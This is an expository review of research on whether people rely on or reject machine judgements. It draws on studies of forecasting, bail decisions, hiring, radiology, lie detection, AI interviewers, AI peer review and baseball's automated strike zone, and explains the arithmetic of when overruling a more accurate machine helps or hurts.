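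The next experiment tested whether people had leaned towards the algorithm only because they never had to compare it with a person. It let some participants choose between advice from the algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 of 52 chose the algorithm.

Logg and colleagues borrowed the airline task from the 2015 aversion studies and had 403 people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. Participants chose the algorithm 88% of the time when the alternative was another participant's estimate and 66% of the time when it was their own. They were equally confident in the algorithm in both cases but trusted themselves more than a stranger. Some of what looks like distrust of machines is therefore ordinary overconfidence, which also leads people to ignore good advice from other people.

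The last numbered experiment compared 301 online participants with 70 professional forecasters who worked in US national security. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the EU by July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to algorithmic advice than to human advice, while the professionals gave little weight to either. The two groups forecast about equally well when given human advice, but the professionals did worse than the online participants when both were given algorithmic advice.

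That accuracy result rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It put the chance of sanctions over a cyberattack at 12%, and the sanctions were then imposed. The groups also differed in more than expertise. The finding is therefore better evidence that these professionals resisted advice in general than that they distrusted algorithms. Learning what professionals do with real cases when they may overrule a machine requires separate evidence from workplaces.

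People can also prefer an algorithm's advice without deferring to it. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people, while the human advice came from one randomly chosen person. Participants gave the algorithm's estimate a weight of 34% and the person's 24%. The researchers calculated that participants should have moved all the way to the algorithm's estimate and halfway to the person's, so they fell 66 points short for the algorithm and 26 points short for the person.

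### Why the results differ

Logg and colleagues see no real contradiction between their findings and the 2015 studies. Their participants knew nothing about the algorithm's record, and the people in the 2015 control groups also either preferred the model or were evenly split. People became more averse to the model after seeing it make mistakes. This is the best-supported explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned who saw the model's forecasts, and four studies with two different tasks gave results in the same direction. But errors don't always have this effect. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Dijkstra in which people preferred the arguments of an "expert system" even after seeing it err.

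Comparing shares across papers is much less reliable. In the follow-up on adjustable models, 47% chose the model for the airline task after learning its average error. Logg and colleagues gave participants no error figure, and 66% chose the model over themselves. This gap doesn't show that the error figure discouraged people from choosing the model, because the 2015 control group had no error figure either and was evenly split. Different samples can produce gaps of this size on their own.

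People are also more willing to rely on a model when the alternative is someone else's judgement rather than their own. The drop from 88% to 66% came from a randomised comparison, and people in the 2015 studies were likewise more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in Study 4 turned away from the model after seeing its errors even though the alternative was a stranger. A developer choosing between a reward model and hired raters may find it easier to trust the model than the raters would, because it would replace their judgement rather than hers.

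How much people appear to rely on a model also depends on how researchers measure it. An all-or-nothing choice counts people as rejecting the model even if they would give it most of the weight. In the 2018 experiments, one group saw each of the model's forecasts and could use them however they liked. In the maths-test study, this group's forecasts differed from the model's by 8.2 percentiles on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model's numbers and had no option to adjust them. That is roughly what one would see if people had moved 56% of the way towards the model. The same calculation gives 67% in the airline study. These figures are rough because they compare different people, but they suggest heavy use of models that most people refused when they had to accept every forecast. Having to choose doesn't always produce aversion, though. Logg and colleagues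 found that two-thirds of people chose the algorithm over themselves.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis that pools results from more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, finds that the preference depends mainly on the type of task. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need to be tailored to an individual, and that they prefer a human if either condition fails. According to MIT Sloan, where Lu teaches, people tend to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales and for dating a painting.

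This accounts for much of the variation between tasks, but it explains less about what people do with proof that a machine is better. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's context, which can differ from how well it performed in front of the participants. The meta-analysis also combines studies of behaviour with studies of stated attitudes, according to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*. Logg and colleagues found appreciation even when people were predicting romantic attraction, where one might expect a personal touch to matter.

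Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), pooled 440 results and found a small average aversion to AI among consumers (−0.21 standard deviations). If responses follow a bell curve, the typical response to AI would fall at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the human alternative. They describe this resistance as changing quickly and often an artefact of how it is studied. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results and found that acceptance depends on the AI's characteristics, such as its capability, its role and how humanlike it is. An average across such varied situations can't predict whether a particular teacher will accept a particular marking program.

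Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, distinguish avoiding an algorithm that outperforms people from "softer" aversion, in which people have no clear evidence about performance. Much of the research concerns the softer kind or its opposite.

| Experiments | What participants knew about the machine's accuracy | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015, people who saw both sets of forecasts | Saw both make errors; 83% saw the model do better | Bet on the model less often than people who hadn't seen it |
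| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015, people who saw only the model | Saw its errors but no human errors | Also bet on it less often |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018, first three studies | Learned its average error but not their own | 32–47% chose it as it was, 68–77% when they could adjust it |
| Dietvorst and Bharti, studies of uncertainty | Some recognised that it was better on average | Chose their own forecasts more often as uncertainty rose |
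| Logg and colleagues, 2019 | Had no record of its performance | Gave its advice more weight than a person's |

Only the first row, and to some extent the work by Dietvorst and Bharti, directly concerns people who have seen a machine do better. The direct evidence therefore comes largely from one group of researchers. The 2015 studies also used simple statistical models, low stakes, and participants with no professional interest in the forecasts. Within those limits, the result is fairly solid. Seeing a machine do better didn't make people more willing to rely on it, and usually made them less willing.

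### Do language models change this?

The experiments on language models mostly test labels and general trust. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people rated the logic of online news comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalisation. Different groups saw the same comments with different labels. The table gives the average rating of the comments with a fallacy, on a scale from 1 to 5.

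| Label | Rating of faulty comments |
|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Labelling a comment as AI-written made little difference compared with no label. Telling people that a human had written it made them far more lenient towards bad reasoning, and they spent less time on the task. The label had little effect on ratings of sound comments. This resembles the 2015 finding that people forgive human errors more easily, although people in that study were choosing a forecaster and here they were judging an argument. Three language models gave much the same ratings whatever the label said. A company that wants raters to compare human and AI answers fairly would therefore do well to hide who wrote them.

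People may also turn to AI because they distrust the human alternatives. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 Colombian students 30 situations, such as wanting to know when the light bulb was invented or wanting revenge, and asked them to choose an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest as a guide. The students chose adults 35% of the time and AI chatbots 28%. They favoured AI for factual questions and humans for social and moral ones. Students who had reported less trust in people were more likely to choose AI.

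The study is small, and its correlations can't show that distrust of people causes trust in AI. The students also had no record of how accurate any of the guides were. But if the pattern holds, one person could defer to an LLM judge because it grades well, and another could defer to the same judge because she distrusts human graders. The second person would have no particular reason to stop deferring if the judge got worse.

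Language models can also show what looks like their reasoning, which the models in the older experiments couldn't do. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that this encourages people to defer. The text that a model generates before its final answer, called chain of thought, often includes phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They argue that this text makes the system seem able to think, and that people then defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do.

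The argument is plausible, but Lack and colleagues don't test it with an experiment, and they acknowledge that visible reasoning needn't increase deference. It might reduce deference if a reader spots a bad step that a verdict alone would have hidden. A direct test would show people the same verdicts with and without reasoning, include some wrong verdicts, and see whether the reasoning made people accept those too. It would also have to show some participants the judge's record against human graders, to find out whether a persuasive explanation influences people more than the record does.

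Lack and colleagues compare a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. Owners soon learn how far to trust the prediction, because they notice when the machine is still running past the predicted time. People using an LLM judge rarely get such feedback, so they are in much the same position as Logg and colleagues' participants, who had advice and a label but no results. An audit that revealed the judge's mistakes would put them closer to the people in the 2015 studies, and could reduce their trust in the judge even if the audit showed that human graders made more.

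## What happens when people may overrule a more accurate machine?

Courts, hospitals and employers usually show a program's assessment to a judge, doctor or manager who can overrule it. People are more willing to use a machine when they have this kind of control, as the experiments with adjustable forecasts found. In principle, they can also correct its mistakes. Whether decisions improve depends on which assessments people overrule.

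### The arithmetic of overruling

When a machine gives a yes-or-no verdict, overruling it removes an error if the verdict was wrong and adds one if it was right. Overrides therefore reduce errors only if the machine was wrong in more than half of the overruled cases.

Suppose a program marks 1,000 exam answers as right or wrong and makes 100 errors. A teacher overrules 200 of its verdicts, of which 40 were wrong. She corrects 40 errors but introduces 160, so the total rises from 100 to 220.

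This teacher has some skill at finding errors. The program was wrong on 10% of all the answers but on 20% of the ones she overruled, twice the rate expected if she had picked answers at random. Even so, her overrides more than doubled the number of errors.

| Wrong verdicts among the 200 she overrules | Program's errors left | New errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (picked at random) | 80 | 180 | 260 |
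| 40 | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| 100 (every error the program made) | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Even if she corrected every one of the program's errors, her other 100 overrides would reverse correct verdicts, leaving as many errors as before. Anyone who overrules more than twice as many verdicts as a machine gets wrong will end up with more errors than the machine made.

The threshold of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose a program clears a scan, and a missed tumour would be nine times as costly as an unnecessary follow-up. A doctor should then overrule the program if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is wrong:

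$$\text{chance the program is wrong} > \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a false alarm} + \text{cost of a miss}} = \frac{1}{1+9}$$

If a doctor thinks missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should overrule a machine's verdict of "tumour" only when she is more than 90% sure that it is wrong. So people can reasonably make overrides that increase the number of errors, if the new errors are much less harmful than the ones they prevent. A fair test of overrides has to distinguish those caused by bad predictions from those caused by different views about which mistakes matter more.

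### Bail judges

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of being arrested again. It recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest re-arrest score and release for everyone else. The judges overruled 18% of all recommendations. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

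The researchers couldn't count the good and bad overrides, because nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge might also overrule the program because she wants to jail fewer people, even if she ranks defendants by risk the same way. To address the second problem, the researchers compared each judge with the program at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the program did would get the same result.

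They still had to estimate how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Like Kleinberg and colleagues in the 2018 bail study, they relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges. They took all defendants below a certain risk score and plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. They then extended the line to a release rate of 100% to estimate what that share would be if every judge released everyone below that score. They repeated this for a range of scores.

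The judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the program's would have at the same release rates, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the program. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing defendants at random, though this figure has a standard error of 14 points. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. Taken at face value, these figures mean the defendants the judges jailed were less risky on average than those they released.

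The result depends heavily on extending those lines correctly. Without the random assignment of cases, researchers could conclude only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the program. A more cautious version, which extends each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allows for the best and worst cases beyond that, still puts the figure at 87% or more. The figure was 91% when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges didn't seem to be accepting more missed court dates to prevent serious crimes.

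### Managers who hire against a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and how they would handle situations at work. A program then rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked.

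Workers hired after the firms introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, which mattered because turnover was high and new workers spent their first weeks in paid training. But managers often hired against the test's ratings, which ranked green applicants highest, then yellow, then red. An exception was counted whenever a manager hired an applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. On average across groups of applicants, managers made 22% of the possible exceptions.

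The firms never learned how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, so the researchers couldn't check individual exceptions and compared managers instead. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. Those workers should have stayed longer if managers made exceptions because they noticed something the test missed. Some exceptions may well have been good, but managers must also have made many out of bias or poor judgement.

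This is weaker evidence than the bail study, because nobody assigned managers at random to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also don't include job offers. If all of a manager's green applicants turned her down and she then hired a yellow one, it would look as though she had ignored the test. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing managers in similar circumstances. They also found no sign that managers were giving up length of service to get more productive workers, though they could check this only in the firms that recorded output per hour, which covered about a quarter of hires.

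### Radiologists who see an AI's prediction

People can also use a machine's prediction to adjust their own judgement instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays from past patients. They saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's estimated probabilities of disease, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both.

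Accuracy here means closeness to the combined assessments of five experienced chest specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. In part of the experiment, radiologists assessed the same patient both with and without the AI's prediction, usually at least two weeks apart. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore see directly how the prediction changed a person's judgement, which had to be inferred in the studies of judges and managers.

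The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but on average the predictions didn't make them more accurate. Their diagnoses improved when the AI was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure and made confident ones less accurate. Clinical histories did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could make good use of information that the AI didn't have.

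Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray as their own reading.

To see how the second mistake does harm, suppose one in five patients like this one has a disease, so the odds are 1 to 4. The radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it, which raises the odds to 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. The AI notices only the same shadow and also reports 50%. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%. If she treats the AI's finding as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice, multiplying the odds by four again to get 16 to 4, or 80%.

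In the researchers' model, a radiologist who gives the AI's prediction too little weight still benefits from seeing it, though less than she could, while double counting can leave her worse off. They concluded that for most cases it would be best to use either the radiologist or the AI alone, and to choose between them based on the AI's prediction. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would do better working with the AI on many more cases.

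### Accusing someone of lying

The bail judges overruled the program far more often when it recommended jail than when it recommended release. An experiment on lie detection found a similar reluctance to accept verdicts against someone. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 people ten short statements, half of them deceptive, about events such as an operation or a car accident. Participants saw a verdict, supposedly from an AI, on a slider from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "truth"), then gave their own verdict on an identical slider.

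The researchers showed simulated AI verdicts that were right 89% of the time to some participants and 54% of the time to others, and told them how accurate the program was. With the 89% version, people moved verdicts of "lie" an average of 17 points towards truth, but moved verdicts of "truth" only 3 points towards lie. With the 54% version, the shifts were 22 and 8 points.

These changes made the results worse. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen true statement would get a more truthful rating than a randomly chosen lie, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The more accurate program scored 0.90 on its own, and the people who saw its verdicts scored 0.76. If people had simply been more cautious and moved every verdict the same fraction of the way to the middle, the statements would have stayed in the same order and the score would not have changed. Because the score fell,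 they must have changed which statements were rated more truthful than others.

People moved furthest from accusations when the AI was most confident, which surprised the researchers. The slider explains part of this, because someone who ignored the AI and always answered 0 would be 45 points away from a verdict of −45 but only 5 points away from −5. The researchers had also assigned the confidence levels at random, so high-confidence accusations were no more likely to be right than low-confidence ones, and participants lost nothing by ignoring the AI's confidence. Their mistake was rejecting so many verdicts from a program that was right 89% of the time.

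Caution about calling someone a liar could justify overruling the better program, but only for someone who strongly preferred missing a lie to making a false accusation. The program's accusations had about an 11% chance of being false, so overruling one without other evidence would make sense only to someone who thought a false accusation more than eight times as bad as a missed lie (0.89 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 8.1). Some people may think that, and a teacher deciding whether to act on a program's claim that a student cheated might have good reason to. But the researchers didn't tell participants what would happen to people accused of lying, and they didn't pay participants for accuracy.

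Overconfidence probably played a part too. On a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better), people who saw the 89% program rated themselves 5.95 on average, slightly above the midpoint. People generally tell lies from truth barely better than chance. Participants who rated themselves higher also moved further from the AI's verdicts, though the correlation was modest (0.34).

Loconte and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a real lie-detection program was right 69% of the time. When people could overrule the program, or adjust its verdicts within limits, accuracy fell to about chance. But in the forecasting experiments, tight limits kept people's errors small. Limits may work less well for yes-or-no verdicts because a small adjustment near the middle of the scale can reverse the verdict.

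### When a person and a machine do better together

A person working with a machine can do better than she would alone and still do worse than the machine. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people who received an algorithm's advice predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people without it, but considerably less accurately than the algorithm. A hospital that only compared doctors who had a machine's advice with doctors who didn't could therefore miss that the advised doctors were less accurate than the machine.

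A tougher test is whether a person and a machine together outperform the better of the two working alone. Loconte and colleagues report that a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found that working together tends to help on tasks where people outperform the AI and to hurt where the AI outperforms people. The lie-detection result fits this pattern.

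An example helps explain why. Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a person 70%, and their errors are independent. On yes-or-no questions, they disagree in 34 cases out of 100. The machine is right in 27 of these and the person in 7, so she would be right to overrule it in only about a fifth of their disagreements. If their accuracies were swapped, she would be right to overrule it in about four-fifths.

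In theory, the less accurate partner could still add a lot. If the person who is right 70% of the time could recognise the 7 cases in 100 where she is right and the machine is wrong, the pair would be right 97% of the time. But she can't rely on feeling sure if she also feels sure in many of the 27 cases where the machine is right and she is wrong.

### When overruling is justified

People can be right to overrule a generally better machine when they have information it lacks. Suppose a program gives an exam paper a very low mark because the second page failed to scan. A teacher with the paper in her hand can see the missing answers, so she should change the mark even if the program is usually a better marker than she is. Cases like this may be too rare for a program to learn from, and too rare for their overall records to show whether the program or the teacher handles them better.

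Frequent overrides are much harder to justify this way. The bail judges overruled nearly one recommendation in five, and most of these cases can't have been rare exceptions. Yet an estimated 10% of the judges did better than the program at the same release rate. After allowing for noise, Angelova and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between judges' performance in earlier and later cases, so the differences between judges weren't just luck.

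The better judges overruled the program about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the facts the program used. They seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates.

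A court would find it difficult to let only the best judges overrule the program, because the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify them reliably. A background in law enforcement was the only trait that predicted who was in the better group, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it. Experience, gender, political party and a law degree didn't predict membership. The better group includes every judge with more than a 10% estimated chance of matching or beating the program, so the survey results apply to a wider set of judges than the top 10%.

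Evidence from medicine is also mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. In another, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they knew more.

A court could also let the program decide only the kinds of cases where judges tend to err. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2024 study by Rambachan, who estimated that at least 20% of judges in another set of bail data made systematic prediction errors. Replacing the judges' decisions where these errors occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to them. The benefit of replacing every decision was less clear, because it depended on how one weighs jailing people against the risk of releasing them.

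### Automation bias

People can also overrule a machine too rarely. *Automation bias* means accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. A teacher who sees that a page is missing and still enters the program's mark has made this mistake.

Measuring how often people follow a machine won't reveal automation bias, because the machine may be right. The radiology experiment comes closer because it measured accuracy. Radiologists who were confident in their own reading became less accurate after seeing the AI's prediction, so it sometimes drew them away from a better judgement. On average, though, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and double counting can explain why its predictions still made some of their readings worse.

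A recommendation can also influence people for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. The lenient decisions may have been right, so this isn't necessarily automation bias. But the results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge might feel safer releasing someone if she can point to a program's recommendation, which would protect her just as well if it was wrong.

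Public pressure can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The increase lasted a few weeks, ending soon after the vote, and misconduct rates barely changed.

There is little sign so far that judges rely too much on these programs. In the first randomised field trial, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, judges who saw recommendations from the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. Their error rates didn't differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen the recommendations. In Virginia, where courts have used a risk score in sentencing since 2003, its influence on judges fell over time.

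## Do people accept being graded by a machine?

Judges and managers who overrule a program keep control of a decision that was theirs to make. Defendants and job applicants never had that control, so they have less reason to resent a machine for taking it. They might even prefer a machine if they think human graders are biased, but they also have more to lose from a wrong grade.

### Job applicants who chose an AI interviewer

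The best evidence comes from real job applicants who could choose their interviewer. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 67,056 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of the applicants who made the choice, 78% picked the AI.

The way the firm offered the choice may have affected the result. Recruiters asked people who applied in person to choose, and 69% chose the AI. People who applied remotely got the choice with their interview invitation. If they didn't answer in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to choose. In this group, 82% chose the AI.

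The AI interviewer was probably popular largely because it was convenient, as it could interview applicants as soon as they received the invitation. Applicants may also have seen it as fairer or liked its more standardised interviews, according to an article from Chicago Booth. Even among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% chose the AI interviewer.

But in all three groups, a human recruiter rather than the AI reviewed the interview, looked at the applicant's standardised test scores and decided whether to make an offer. The AI told applicants this at the start of the call, so those who distrusted machine judgement had little reason to avoid it. The 78% is therefore evidence that people will let a machine interview them, but not that they will let it decide whether they get an offer.

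The applicants who took the AI interview did slightly better than those who saw a recruiter.

| Share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed a month after starting | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The firm's recruiters hadn't expected this. Asked to predict the results, 48% thought applicants interviewed by the AI would be less likely to stay in the job, and only 13% thought they would be more likely. The AI covered more of the interview topics on average (6.8, compared with 5.5 for recruiters), which may have given the recruiters more information about each applicant. A later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

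Applicants in the two groups rated the interview as similarly fair and were about as likely to recommend the firm to a friend. Those interviewed by the AI found the conversation less natural, but fewer of them reported gender discrimination (3.3%, compared with 6.0% of those interviewed by a recruiter). Only 14% of those sent the survey completed it, so applicants' choices and job outcomes are stronger evidence than these ratings.

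About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to a machine. *Better Together* (2025) describes a different hiring process, in which only about a quarter of invited applicants completed an AI interview. That interview took 30 to 40 minutes, though, so its length may have put people off as much as being interviewed by an AI did.

### Authors who received an AI review

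Researchers' work is also graded when they submit a paper to a conference. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversee the decisions.

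Across the 5,834 responses, the AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest gap was in identifying technical errors, where the AI reviews led by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents thought the AI reviews were worse at separating major problems from minor ones and more likely to contain technical errors of their own. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and senior researchers did, which suggests that people mind being criticised by a machine less than one might expect.

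Authors rated the AI reviews as more thorough whether the conference had accepted or rejected their paper. This suggests that they didn't just prefer whichever review was kinder, though the survey can't rule that out.

These were volunteers at an AI conference, who are probably more open to the technology than most people. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewer. Only 13.8% of the reviewers and senior researchers said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The authors were therefore rating useful feedback from a machine that had little influence over whether their paper was accepted. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly, and these matter a great deal in acceptance decisions. Many respondents also objected in principle, arguing that using AI undermines trust in peer review.

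### Baseball players who can appeal to a machine

In sport, machines make official calls. According to Gulfshore Business, Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, is already widely used in tennis. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic calling in 2025. Major League Baseball uses the same technology but gives it a smaller role.

When a batter doesn't swing, an umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a defined zone and a ball if it didn't. Since the 2026 season, the batter, catcher or pitcher has been able to challenge a call by tapping their cap or helmet, and the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) then decides. According to CBS News' *MLB approves robot umpires as part of challenge system next season*, each team gets two challenges per game, plus more in extra innings, and keeps a challenge if it succeeds.

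The league had also tested having the machine call every pitch. WBBJ's *MLB will use robot umpires in 2026* explains that the league chose challenges partly to protect pitch framing. A catcher frames a pitch by catching it so that it looks like a strike, which can influence an umpire but not a machine. Full automation would have made some catchers less valuable because they could no longer influence the grader.

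John Stanton, who chaired the committee that approved the change, told Michigan Public (2025) that challenges correct important mistakes while "retaining the human element of the game". Three of the committee's four player members voted in favour, after 22 of the 30 teams had supported the idea, according to an Associated Press report carried by SuperTalk. The fan site Metsmerized Online says players and fans preferred challenges to full automation.

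Over the season, players challenged 10,557 calls and won 54% of the challenges, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players challenge only the calls that look wrong to them, so the 54% is not the umpires' error rate across all calls. Three weeks into the season, CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors* reported that players had challenged about one call in 39.

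The CBS Sports figures imply that umpires make about 13,700 ball and strike calls a week. theScore's *MLB's incoming challenge system isn't the blanket fix you think it is* put missed calls at around 1,000 a week before the change, which gives an error rate of about 7%, or 11 to 12 mistakes per game. Challenges overturned 2.3 calls per game in 2026, so if umpires made about as many mistakes as before, players corrected only around a fifth of them. This estimate is rough because theScore's figure is a round number from the previous season.

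Players were fairly good at spotting umpires' mistakes. Catchers won 59% of their challenges and batters 49%, far above the 7% they could expect from challenging calls at random. CBS Sports attributes the gap to the catcher's better view and to batters who challenge out of frustration. A batter's belief that a call was wrong is therefore useful evidence, but it is mistaken about half the time, even when he is willing to risk a challenge on it.

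The arrangement may also make umpires more careful. Dave Roberts, manager of the Los Angeles Dodgers, said umpiring was getting better because nobody wants to be embarrassed.

Baseball players have accepted a machine's calls over a person's in a job where careers depend on the result. But a pitch either passes through the strike zone or it doesn't, and the player's personality and history don't affect the answer. Most grades that people care about are less clear-cut, and the personality and history of the person being graded can matter.

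### Being reduced to a number

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, studied decisions in which personal qualities matter, such as promotions and layoffs. In five experiments, participants read about a decision process run by an algorithm or by people and rated its fairness from 1 to 7. Three of the experiments compared the two directly and gave these averages.

| Participants | Decision | Run by people | Run by an algorithm |
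|---|---|---|---|
| 199 online workers | Promotions or layoffs | 4.92 | 4.21 |
| 197 students | Performance reviews | 4.35 | 3.87 |
| 1,654 university employees | Promotions, layoffs and pay | 3.52 | 3.35 |

The online workers expected the algorithm to consider more factors than managers would (7.5 on average, versus 6.0), and to consider measurable things, such as hours worked, just as well. But they expected it to give less weight to qualities such as leadership and attitude, and this expectation statistically accounted for part of the difference in perceived fairness. Newman and colleagues call this complaint reductionism. People believe that an algorithm turns them into numbers and then can't put those numbers in context.

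The university employees had the most personal reason to care, because they knew their employer was planning changes to its personnel practices, but they showed the smallest effect. If one picked at random an employee who had read about the human team and another who had read about the algorithm, the first would give the higher fairness rating only about 53% of the time. Using numbers made a bigger difference. Employees rated a process based on profitability, hours and completed projects 0.28 points lower than one based on leadership, attitude and potential, while replacing the human team with an algorithm lowered ratings by 0.17 points. So part of the objection to algorithms also applies to people who evaluate employees by numbers.

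Describing the algorithm as one that considers personal qualities didn't remove the rest of the gap. Explaining it in more detail didn't help either. In another experiment, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could lead to job opportunities. When they were told little about the grading, they rated human and algorithmic evaluators as about equally fair. Explaining that the grader would consider information such as past accomplishments, facial expressions and tone of voice raised fairness ratings for the human evaluator but not for the algorithm. The students seem to have doubted that a program could make good use of that information.

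Letting people adjust the algorithm's result, which had helped in the forecasting experiments, did not help here either. When 189 online workers judged a company's process for awarding bonuses, they rated processes driven mainly by an algorithm as less fair than those driven mainly by people. They considered a process algorithm-driven even when staff could adjust the algorithm's results by up to 10%. A small adjustment gives the manager some control but gives none to the employee who receives the bonus. Participants considered the process fairer when staff made the decision and could consult an algorithm.

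This may be why applicants in the Philippines rated the AI interview as no less fair than the human one, since a recruiter made the decision either way. They had also just been through a real interview, whereas most participants in the fairness experiments were imagining a process they had read about. Attitudes to AI may have changed between the two studies as well.

Despite the paper's title, Newman and colleagues never told participants that the algorithm was less biased or more accurate than people. The experiments show that people assume an algorithm will miss something important about them, but not whether they would still reject it after seeing proof that it missed less than a manager does. The closest case in the paper is an anecdote about Google, whose engineers rejected an algorithm for hiring and promotion decisions even though management could show that it was as accurate as the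 existing process and more efficient.

### Which objections would better accuracy answer?

A student may object to a program marking her essay because she thinks it makes more mistakes than a teacher. The school can answer this objection by showing her evidence that the program is more accurate, as long as she agrees with how the school decided which marks were correct.

She may instead think that the program will miss what is particular to her essay. The program's better average accuracy only partly addresses this concern. Suppose a teacher and the program each mark 90 conventional essays and 10 unusual ones. The program marks 86 of the conventional essays and 4 of the unusual ones correctly, while the teacher marks 72 and 8 correctly. The program is right 90% of the time and the teacher 80%, but a student with an unusual essay is twice as likely to get the right mark from the teacher. To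 answer her, the school would need to know how well the program marks essays like hers. Even then, she might feel that she deserves a reader who tries to understand what she wrote.

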